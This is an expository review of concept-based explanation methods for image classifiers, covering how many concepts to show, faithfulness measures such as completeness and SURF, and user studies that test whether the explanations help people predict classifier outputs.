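Each image was a weighted sum of several concepts, and the researchers found such sums hard to interpret, so looking at individual images did not solve the problem. Their alternative defines a concept as a small set of images that one network treats as similar and the other does not. They also tested it by removing "spotted wing" from the 112 human-defined concepts used by a bird classifier. The new method produced a set of images that mixed spotted and unspotted wings. A variant of NMF gave explanations that looked the same with and without the concept and were unrelated to spots.

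## Choosing the number of concepts by faithfulness to the model

DCNE chooses the number of concepts to fit human memory. Another way is to measure how much of the network's class score a set of concepts reproduces, and add concepts until the unexplained part is small or stops shrinking. The number this gives depends heavily on what counts as one concept.

### Channels, directions and subspaces

CRP treats each channel as a concept, but a channel can respond to several unrelated things. Suppose channel 1 responds to fur and wheels, channel 2 only to fur, and channel 3 only to wheels. A patch of fur might produce the activations (2, 3, 0) and a wheel (2, 0, 3). Channel 1's reference images would show both dogs and cars, so no single name would fit it. The three activations together, however, distinguish fur from wheels.

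CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for such combinations. It cuts images into square patches, records the activations for each patch and factorizes the resulting table by NMF, according to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025). Each component is a direction, a fixed mixture of channels in a ratio such as 2 : 3 : 0. CRAFT merges channels that are active together, whereas DCNE merges channels that mark the same place. CRAFT can also repeat the factorization at earlier layers to split a concept into sub-concepts.

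CRAFT finds concepts separately for each class. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used it to compare the "basketball" and "volleyball" scores for a basketball photograph. The concept lists for both classes contained what looked like a floor concept, but CRAFT does not show whether the two floor concepts are the same.

A single direction can be too narrow. Dog heads seen from the front and from the side might produce (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0), which would take two directions to describe. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) instead lets a concept be a subspace, which contains every combination of several directions, so one plane could cover both views. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, proceed as follows:

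1. Run a set of images through the network and record the activations of all channels at each position of the last hidden layer. Each such list is a feature vector.
2. Cluster the feature vectors so that each one can be written as a combination of a few others in its cluster.
3. Find the main directions within each cluster by principal component analysis. They span the concept's subspace.
4. Split the feature vectors of a new image into one part per concept and a remainder at right angles to all the concepts.
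5. Multiply each part by the class weights. The results add up to the class score, apart from the bias.

Step 4 splits the activation of mixed channels between concepts. For example, if one position contains both fur and a wheel and has the activations (4, 3, 3), fur gets (2, 3, 0) and the wheel gets (2, 0, 3), so each concept gets half of channel 1's activation.

Because MCD works on the coarse grid of the last layer, its concept maps are blocky and can be hard to recognise. HU-MCD, a version by Grobrügge and colleagues, therefore clusters image segments instead of grid cells. A segmentation model outlines the objects and parts in each photograph. The classifier then processes each segment with the rest of the image masked at every layer after the first, so the background doesn't have to be filled with an artificial colour. The remaining steps follow MCD.

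### How much of a class the concepts cover

Vielhaben and colleagues choose the number of concepts by a completeness score. Let w be the vector of class weights in the last layer and w_rest the part of it at right angles to all the concepts. Then

completeness = 1 − |w_rest|² / |w|²

Suppose the class weight vector w is (3, 4) and the only concept is the first channel. The remainder is (0, 4), so completeness is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. For an image with average activations of (2, 0.25), the concept contributes 6 of the 7 points in the class score. For an image with (1, 3), it contributes 3 of 15. Completeness is computed from the class weights alone, so the share of a particular image's score that the concepts explain can be much higher or lower.

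On a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes, MCD reached a completeness of 0.5 with an average of 4.8 concepts, compared with 146.7 single, orthogonal directions found by principal component analysis. Vielhaben and colleagues present this as a thirtyfold gain in conciseness, but MCD's subspaces had 44.2 dimensions on average, so 4.8 of them contain roughly 212 directions, more than the 146.7 they replace. The reader has fewer concepts to look at, but each can vary in many more ways, and a few example images can't show all that variation.

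Vielhaben and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, one enormous subspace would cover everything without explaining anything. K-means clustering came closer to this extreme, with 2.7 concepts of 74.7 dimensions each, and the concepts looked broad and hard to tell apart. Forcing MCD's subspaces to be at right angles caused a different problem, because one concept then covered the whole dog in a photograph of a golden retriever, while unrestricted MCD separated the head from the fur.

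The number of concepts needed also depends on how the network was trained. With five concepts per class, one ResNet-50 reached a completeness of 0.89, while another with the same architecture but a newer training procedure reached 0.49. Even with 30 concepts, the second network's completeness was lower than the first's with three. A number chosen for one classifier therefore can't be reused for another, even for the same classes.

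HU-MCD sets the number of clusters for each class to the average number of segments per image. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* lists 11 clusters for airliners (completeness 0.65) and 20 for police vans (completeness 0.79). This rule adapts to the class, but the number of visible parts in a picture may not match the number of features the network uses.

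### Networks whose concepts add up to the score

MCD leaves a remainder that has no interpretation. FaCT, the model that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built, removes the remainder by changing the network.

The layers of a B-cos network have no biases. Each layer multiplies its weighted sums by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input, which makes an output large only when the two point in similar directions. For a given image these factors are fixed, so each output is exactly a sum of contributions from the layer below.

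A sparse autoencoder sits between two of the classifier's layers. It is a small network that rewrites the activations at each position as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and usually at most 16 or 32 are active at one position. Each entry is a concept that all classes share. A channel that responds to both fur and wheels can contribute to a separate entry for each. The layers above receive only the rewritten activations, so no information bypasses the concepts.

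One way to choose how many concepts to show is to add them from the largest contribution down until they cover a chosen share of the total. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues count the concepts needed to cover 80% of the positive contributions, and this number is far smaller than the number of concepts active in the image. The count leaves out evidence against the class. For example, if four concepts contribute 5, 3, 2 and −4, the first two cover 80% of the positive total, but they add up to 8, while the class score is 6.

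Exact sums do not guarantee a useful explanation either. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions at an early layer. The cause was a small group of concepts that were active in every image, probably because they represent an average activation. These concepts matter to the calculation but contain no information about a particular image. When the researchers kept that group, accuracy no longer collapsed. FaCT's ranking was still better at identifying important concepts than two older importance measures.

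FaCT's explanations are also faithful only to FaCT, so they do not explain an ordinary ResNet already in use. Inserting the dictionary lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same network without it.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were from 1 to 5. The sample contained 200 FaCT concepts and 60 single channels from the network without the dictionary, each shown with the ten images that activated it most. The volunteers found the FaCT concepts much easier to interpret, which is some evidence that single channels often mix concepts.

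For the FaCT concepts, some volunteers saw only the images and others also saw attribution maps. Those who saw the maps rated early-layer concepts about half a point higher on average. However, the chart of this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of those low scores will have been due to chance, so a second group would probably have rated these concepts higher even without maps. The volunteers only rated the concepts and did not use them to predict or correct anything.

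### The SURF measure

MCD and FaCT each come with their own definition of a complete explanation, as do most of their competitors. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a common test called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. It tries to predict the network's output using only what the explanation contains:

1. Compute how strongly each of a class's concepts is present in the image, using the explanation method's own procedure.
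2. Multiply each value by the importance that the method gives the concept for that class.
3. Add the products to get a predicted class score, and repeat this for every class.
4. Average the absolute differences between the predicted and actual scores over all classes.
5. Convert both sets of scores to probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose a class has two concepts with values of 3 and 1 and importances of 2 and 0.5. The predicted score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. If the actual score is 8, the error is 1.5. For step 5, suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the predicted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

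Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier measures gave explanations too much help, because they relied on computation that a person looking at five concepts cannot do. The test for ICE, another NMF method, uses the concepts to rebuild the full feature vector and feeds it to the network's own last layer. The test for ConceptSHAP trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the vector. Both tests also ignore the importance scores, which are part of what the reader sees, and check only one class per image. Deletion tests have the same weaknesses for concepts as for single maps.

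To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja used a "perfect" explanation, with the class weights as the concept and their length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomized the concepts too. The error from a sound measure should be zero at first and increase after each step. The table shows the probability errors.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
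|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's test | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's test did not detect the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's test scored random concepts above perfect ones. SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, but it barely separated the perfect explanation from the one with random importances. SURF's prediction had the same top class as the network's for 97.5% of images when only the importances were random, and for 1.3% when the concepts were random too.

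The scale of the importances probably explains much of this error. If two classes have scores of 6 and 2, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. Dividing every importance by ten gives scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, an error of 0.38, even though the concepts' relative importance is unchanged. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to each concept and were not designed as multipliers. SURF's objection is valid if readers will use them as multipliers, but a large error does not prove that CRAFT found the wrong concepts.

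### Using the error curve to choose a number

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 categories.

| Method | Unit | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | dictionary entry | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | subspace | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | subspace | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
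| CRAFT | direction | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | direction | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | direction | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | direction | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Four of them almost always reproduced the network's top prediction but were badly wrong about the other classes. One reason they give is that most methods extract a class's concepts only from images of that class, so a "teapot" concept may behave unpredictably on a photograph of a chair.

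"Five concepts" also means different things in different rows. A subspace contains many directions, and Kumar and Ahuja calculated a separate importance for each direction from the network's class weights. MCD and HU-MCD therefore used far more numbers than CRAFT, and those numbers were suited to predicting the score. The ranking of the methods also varied with the network. On a VGG-11, ICE's probability error was 0.616 and MCD's was 0.738.

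Kumar and Ahuja then raised the number of concepts. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD had a smaller error than MCD when there were few concepts, but MCD overtook it as the number grew. Grobrügge and colleagues had reported that HU-MCD was more faithful, but they based this on deletion tests.

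The subspace methods' steady improvement is largely due to how they are built. Their only error is the contribution of the remainder, which SURF leaves out because a reader can't interpret it. Adding subspaces usually shrinks the remainder, and with no remainder the prediction would be exact. CRAFT has no such guarantee, because each new concept adds a term to a sum that isn't fitted to the class score.

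Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number at which the curve levels off. The procedure is to find concepts several times with different numbers, measure the SURF error on new images each time, and stop when another concept hardly helps. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Number of concepts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability error | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
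| Gain per added concept | – | 0.15 | 0.065 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

A user who wants a gain of at least 0.01 per concept would choose six concepts, and one who wants at least 0.05 would choose four. The choice of limit is a judgement about the reader's time. Six concepts are enough only in the sense that two more would add little, because the curve levels off at an error of 0.37. A user who needs an error below 0.2 would need a different method rather than a different number of concepts. It makes sense to draw a curve for each class, since classes can differ as much as airliners and police vans do in HU-MCD.

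The error alone can't determine how many concepts to use. The "perfect" explanation had one concept per class and no error, but each concept was just the network's own definition of the class. A low error is informative only if people can recognise the concepts.

SURF is also limited for CRP and DCNE because it applies only to the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum. DCNE's ten maps draw on channels from every layer.

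### Switching channels off and on

For other layers, one can remove concepts inside the network and see how the output changes. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) does this for two networks that outline objects pixel by pixel (UNet and DeepLabV3+) and two that draw boxes around them (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6). It treats each channel as a concept, as CRP does.

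Concept flipping sets the highest-ranked channels to zero one after another and measures how far the output falls. Concept insertion starts with every channel at zero and restores the highest-ranked ones first. If the ranking is good, the output changes quickly in both tests. The scores average the change over 100 predictions and several layers.

They also measured two kinds of complexity. One is the variation of a channel's scores between predictions of the same class. The other is the share of channels needed to cover 80% of the total attribution. These are the results for YOLOv6:

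| Ranking by | Flipping (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Variation | Channels for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus rule | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.39 | 21.9% |
| LRP, gamma rule | 1.34 | 1.72 | 0.56 | 17.8% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.45 | 1.37 | 0.94 | 22.5% |
| Gradient | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 27.3% |
| Largest activation | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.22 | 44.4% |
| Average activation | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 49.2% |

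The LRP rankings beat both activation rankings on flipping and insertion in all four networks. Activation is a poor guide when a picture contains several objects. In a photograph of a horse and rider, channels for the rider may be strongly active but contribute nothing to detecting the horse. One YOLOv6 channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in the picture, although the explanation was for only one of them.

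Activation scores varied least, which Dreyer and colleagues count as lower complexity. But a ranking that ignored the image would not vary at all, so low variation can also mean that the scores contain little information about the prediction. The share of channels better reflects the reader's workload, and activation did worst on that measure. Dreyer and colleagues consider the gamma rule a good compromise between faithfulness and complexity in most of their experiments.

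Even the gamma rule's explanations needed many channels. In a layer of 512, its 17.8% would be 91 channels, and the 41.5% on YOLOv5 would be 212. An explanation with ten channels from such a layer would leave out most of the relevance.

A target of 80% can also leave out a small contribution that matters. Dreyer and colleagues found that YOLOv6 partly relied on dogs to detect frisbees. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was in the picture and hardly changed it otherwise. Someone checking for such shortcuts might care more about the dog channels than the frisbee channels.

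### Teapots and vases

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), a study from the University of Bamberg, counts the CRP concepts that distinguish a teapot from a vase. The researchers paired pictures with the most similar picture of the other class and ranked the channels of a VGG-16 layer by relevance for each picture. They divided each ranking into four bands and kept only the channels that fell in a given band for one picture but not the other. They measured the length of the explanation by the number of channels left.

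| Relevance band | Median length | Middle half of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | about 17 | 14 to 21 |
| Strong | about 40 | 35 to 45 |
| Low | about 78 | 70 to 85 |
| Very low | about 100 | 90 to 110 |

The researchers conclude that highly relevant concepts are more discriminative and lead to shorter explanations. But each band holds a quarter of the total relevance, so bands of weaker concepts must contain more of them. If eleven concepts had relevances of 25, 13, 12, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, the four bands would contain one, two, three and five concepts. The counts would rise even if the 512 channels had random relevances, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bands would then contain about 69, 81, 106 and 256 channels.

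The lengths need not rise in quite the same way, because the researchers removed channels that the two pictures shared. If the pictures shared all their weakest channels, the last band would have length zero. In general, though, larger bands leave more unmatched channels. Two random sets of 10 channels out of 512 leave about 20 unmatched, and two random sets of 50 leave about 90. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of channels, such as the top 20 and the next 20. If strong concepts are more discriminative, a larger share of the top 20 should be unmatched than of the next 20.

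The figures show that CRP spreads relevance widely over channels. Even the strongest quarter typically left 17 concepts to look at once those shared by the two pictures were removed.

The study also tested whether explanation lengths stayed the same when the pictures changed. Turning the pictures upside down made little difference, except in the weakest band. Visual noise had a large effect, but the paper reports shorter explanations in its results section and longer ones in its discussion. The signs of the test statistics fit the discussion, if they have the same meaning for noise as for most of the rotation results.

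## Testing concept explanations on people

A set of concepts can reproduce a class score almost exactly even if people can't understand the concepts. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give people a task with a right answer and compare those who saw the explanation with those who did not. Asking people whether an explanation seems clear is easier, but they often give good ratings to explanations that did not help them.

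### How to measure help

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, treat understanding a classifier as being able to predict its output. Their participants first study some images together with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each. They then see new images without explanations and guess what the classifier will answer. The score is

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

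If people who trained without explanations guess right 60% of the time and people who trained with them guess right 75% of the time, the utility is 1.25.

Hiding the explanation during the test matters because the explanation could give away the classifier's prediction. Suppose a useless method drew a red square whenever the classifier predicted "wolf" and a blue one whenever it predicted "husky". People could name the prediction from the square's color without knowing how the classifier works.

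Participants also have to predict the classifier's answer, even when it is wrong. For classes that people might already know, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who relied on recognising huskies would therefore predict the classifier's answer correctly only about half the time.

Each participant sees only one method, so nobody can carry over what they learned from another. One group gets no explanations. Another gets heatmaps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay closer attention.

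### Predicting a classifier from single maps

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. There were three tasks:

- A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
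- A classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape.
- A ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table gives the utility of each method. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
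| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies. After the third round, people who used it predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people without explanations. On the leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave a statistically significant improvement, probably because Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf, though they can show that snow matters. No method helped with the foxes.

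To find out why, Colin and colleagues compared utility with three properties of the maps. Faithfulness, measured by a deletion test, did not predict utility, and some of the methods that do best in deletion tests were among the least useful. They estimated map complexity from how well the maps compressed as JPEG files. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky task, but the result for the leaves was inconclusive.

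The third property was how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, which correlated strongly with utility. The regions were very similar for the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude that people may need to know what the classifier detected as well as where.

The evidence for this explanation is limited because the correlation depends largely on differences between three tasks. The fox task also differed in other ways. For example, the network's mistakes may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 images. Colin and colleagues did not test a method that shows concepts, so they could not check whether the missing information would have helped.

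### The black border experiment

The user study in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* tested concept explanations on people. Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks. For the first, they put a thick black border around the training images of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border became a clue to the class. For the second, they put the border around every training image, so it gave no clue to the class.

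They then added the border to test images and explained both networks' predictions. To make sure they knew the right answers, they also cropped the border out and measured how the class scores changed. Cropping lowered the first network's score by 31.2% on average, and by at least 20% for every image in the study. The second network's score changed by less than 2%.

The researchers assigned 25 Mechanical Turk workers to each of five methods: CRP, LRP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP, which covers many combinations of regions to estimate how much each region contributes. Every worker saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and said whether or not the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The table gives both ratings as percentages of the scale.

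| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Overall accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | about 69% | about 48% | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | about 70% | about 44% | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

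The approximate rates for SHAP and LRP follow from their accuracy A and their F1-score F, which combines the share of affected predictions that people caught with the share of their "yes" answers that were right. Since half of the explanations came from each network,

correct "yes" rate = F · (1 − A) / (1 − F)

For LRP, which has an F1-score of 61.6%, the formula gives 0.616 × 0.434 / 0.384 = 0.70. It also reproduces the known rates for the other three methods to within half a percentage point.

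With every method, people were better at recognizing when the border influenced a prediction than when it did not. Asking about a border probably encourages people to answer yes. The LRP group answered yes for about 70% of the predictions that depended on the border and 56% of those that did not, so the maps made little difference to their answers. The CRP group answered yes for 89% and 27%, respectively.

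The single maps failed for different reasons. LRP and Grad-CAM maps shifted towards the edges when the border mattered, but some also put a lot of relevance there when the border didn't matter. SHAP divided the border among many small regions, so covering one left most of the border in place. The integrated gradients maps were noisy.

CRP's lead of 17 percentage points over Grad-CAM is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For each of the four most relevant channels in one late layer, Achtibat and colleagues showed the CRP group a conditional map, the parts of the photograph that the map marked, a set of reference images and a short text label. Software wrote the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. A worker who read a label about a black frame could have answered correctly without looking at the map. No group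 received the maps without the labels or the reference images, so the study cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effects of these additions.

The workers also knew which artefact to look for, whereas someone checking a new classifier usually doesn't know whether it relies on a border, a watermark or something else. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this prior knowledge may have affected the results and want future studies to test people who don't have it. Their border was also easy to recognise because it looked the same in every picture.

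Even so, the study is evidence that people can make good use of a small part of a CRP explanation. Four channels were enough for most people to answer this question. By comparison, in the same layer of an ordinary VGG-16, the researchers needed an average of 58 channels to cover 85% of the relevance that supported a prediction, and switching off the 14 most relevant channels lowered the network's output by 85%.

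### Confidence, clarity and trust

People who used CRP were the most accurate but rated their explanations the least clear. People who used integrated gradients were the most confident but the least accurate. Confidence was only 0.9 points higher for integrated gradients than for CRP, and clarity was only 0.8 points lower for CRP than for Grad-CAM. Both gaps are smaller than their standard errors, so they are too small to mean much.

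The integrated gradients group, whose answers were no better than chance, felt about as confident as the CRP group, who were right four times out of five. LRP's maps also scored almost eight points higher than CRP's for clarity, although they helped far less. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the amount of information in the CRP explanations overwhelmed some workers. If so, people disliked the added complexity but still answered more accurately with it.

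In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can also make people trust wrong predictions. In one task, 50 Mechanical Turk workers looked at bird photographs with Grad-CAM maps and judged whether the network's prediction was right. The researchers left out the species names so that nobody could answer from their own knowledge of birds. The workers believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

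In a harder task, workers saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. They did so 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked which species the network had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time even for its wrong predictions. People could therefore tell something from the maps about what the network had chosen, but not whether it had chosen correctly. This is not necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM, since a faithful map of a wrong prediction may mark the bird as neatly as a map of a correct one.

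People's confidence in the prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map located the object. Localization, where Grad-CAM does best in automatic tests, is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to a map.

In all their studies, Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well they understood the method they had used. The average rating was 3.8 after the task, a little below "good", and fell to 3.5 after participants saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

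Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they required a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. People may therefore accept a less accurate classifier to get explanations that do not help them catch its mistakes.

The same project shows how hard it is to test complex explanations fairly. One of the methods, ProtoTree, classifies a bird in up to ten steps by comparing parts of the photograph with stored image patches. The full explanation overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions themselves. Colin and colleagues object to adapting explanations like this because their complexity is part of what a test should measure. But a test of the full explanation would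 mostly measure who gives up if it is too much for people to finish.

### Eight, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, varied the number of concepts directly. They used named concepts such as "bed" and "lamp" rather than channels, and explained each class's score as a weighted sum of these concepts. For example, "bedroom" might get 2 points for a bed, 1 for a lamp and −1 for a sink. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph, and a program added up the scores for four classes. A fourth group had no concepts to mark and saw ten example photographs for each class.

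| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Network's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Ten example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

As the list grew, participants marked a smaller share of the concepts present in a photograph (the second column of percentages), perhaps because they hurried. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept in the short list and 1.4 seconds in the long one. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, people in the 32-concept group saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming. Their results might have been worse with ten.

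Although recognition was lower with 32 concepts than with eight, predictions were about as accurate. However, for the three concept groups, the last column counts how often the concepts people had marked gave the network's choice the highest score. The researchers also chose photographs for which perfect marking would always give the right answer. The figures therefore measure how well people recognise the concepts, not how well they can reason with them.

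The concept explanations had no clear advantage over the example photographs either. The gap between the eight-concept explanations and the photographs was 4.8 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about eight points with 25 people in each group.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, largely because of participants' stated preferences. When offered explanations of different sizes, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% chose four, the smallest option. Participants chose after seeing charts of how many predictions each size explained correctly, so their answers depended on how much accuracy the extra concepts added.

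The limit of 32 is therefore the amount of detail that most people will accept, not a measured limit on understanding, since nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts. A stronger reason to keep the list short is that participants took more than two and a half times as long with 32 concepts as with eight, and the predictions did not improve. The limit for CRP may be lower, because a reader has to work out what each channel means from pictures, whereas these participants only had to look for a named object.

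### ConEx

Elisha and colleagues try to combine named concepts with attribution maps. Their method, ConEx, works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o suggests visual attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill.
2. A segmentation model looks for the attributes in photographs of the class and outlines them. ConEx drops any that appear in fewer than 15% of the photographs or cover too little of the object.
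3. For each remaining concept, a program averages the network's activations over 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average over 100 examples of other concepts. The difference is the concept's vector.
4. In a new image, the program marks positions where the activations match the vector, then multiplies this map by LRP relevance. A position scores highly only if the network detects the concept there and also uses it.
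5. The program covers each concept's region and records how far the class probability falls. It weights the concept maps by these drops and adds them up to make the final map.

On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, ConEx scored 59.11 for insertion (higher is better) and 8.49 for deletion (lower is better). The next best method, integrated iterated attributions, scored 58.03 and 9.53, and Grad-CAM scored 54.81 and 12.74. ConEx has an advantage in these tests because its step 5 already covers regions and measures the drop, much as a deletion test does.

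ConEx also led on FunnyBirds, the benchmark of computer-generated birds, with a completeness score of 0.78 against 0.76 for the next best method. Here the researchers gave it the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as concepts, the same parts the benchmark uses to judge explanations.

Elisha and colleagues also varied how strictly step 2 filters the concepts. The insertion score fell to 57.41 with 1,022 concepts across all of ImageNet, and to 56.81 with 5,835. They think the strict filter removed useful concepts and the loose one let in noisy ones. More concepts did not always make the explanation more faithful.

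The user study compared ConEx with MCD, which represents concepts as subspaces, and ACE, an older method that clusters image segments. The 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates from the same class. They also marked which concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised |
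|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

For ConEx, people's descriptions of the same concept were also more alike, and their descriptions of different concepts were less alike. This is useful because a concept is hard to discuss if everyone gives it a different name. However, participants could pick up to three candidates, and someone who always picked three at random would include the right one 60% of the time. How to interpret these percentages therefore depends on how the scoring treats multiple answers.

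None of these questions required participants to predict what the classifier would do. A person who knew nothing about the network could match a highlighted beak to other beaks. ConEx also has an advantage in naming, because its concepts start out as words. If GPT-4o suggested an attribute that people recognise easily but the network ignores, the concept could still score well in this test.

Participants also rated the ConEx concept sets between 7.9 and 8.5 out of ten for clarity, meaningfulness and how well they fitted the class. The researchers did not collect ratings of other methods, and in the black border experiment clarity ratings did not predict how well people performed.

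The study used the ten most influential concepts of each class, with ten example images of each concept. It tested no other number, so it can't show whether ten is a good choice. It is also unclear how many classes have ten concepts, because ConEx found only 3,602 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which is fewer than four per class on average unless classes share concepts.

### Miller's seven items

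Kondapaneni and colleagues cited George Miller's 1956 paper on the number seven to justify their ten maps. Miller discussed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a single tone, for example, and had to say which of several known tones it was. They began to make mistakes when there were more than about six tones. In the other, people repeated a list they had just heard, and most could manage about seven items. Miller did not think the two limits had the same cause.

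He also stressed that an item can be large. Someone who remembers the letters F, B, I, C, I, A as the familiar names FBI and CIA has two items to remember instead of six. Later experimenters tried to stop people from grouping items or silently repeating them, and found lower limits. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the capacity of short-term memory at about four items.

Neither figure is a good reason to show ten maps, since ten is more than both seven and four. What counts as an item is also hard to define. A birdwatcher might see three maps of the head as one "head pattern", while a beginner has to deal with each map separately. Each CRP concept comes with a map and several reference images, so it could count as one item or many.

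A more basic problem is that memory experiments test what people can recall once the material is gone, whereas maps stay on the screen and readers can look at them again. Colin and colleagues reduced the load on memory by letting participants look back at training examples during the test. Readers still need some memory, for example to compare the first map with the tenth or to apply what they have learned to a new photograph.

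The time needed to look through the maps is a better argument for showing only a few. The fastest rate in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues was 1.4 seconds per item. At that rate, a reader would need 14 seconds per photograph for ten CRP maps, seven minutes for 300, and more than three hours for all 8,000. CRP maps would probably take longer, since a reader also has to work out what each one shows.

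Kondapaneni and colleagues would like to use DCNE's maps to teach people to tell similar species apart, as Mac Aodha and colleagues did with single explanations in 2018. Such a study could also compare groups that learn the waxwings and sparrows with one, four, ten or 30 maps per photograph, then identify new birds without maps.

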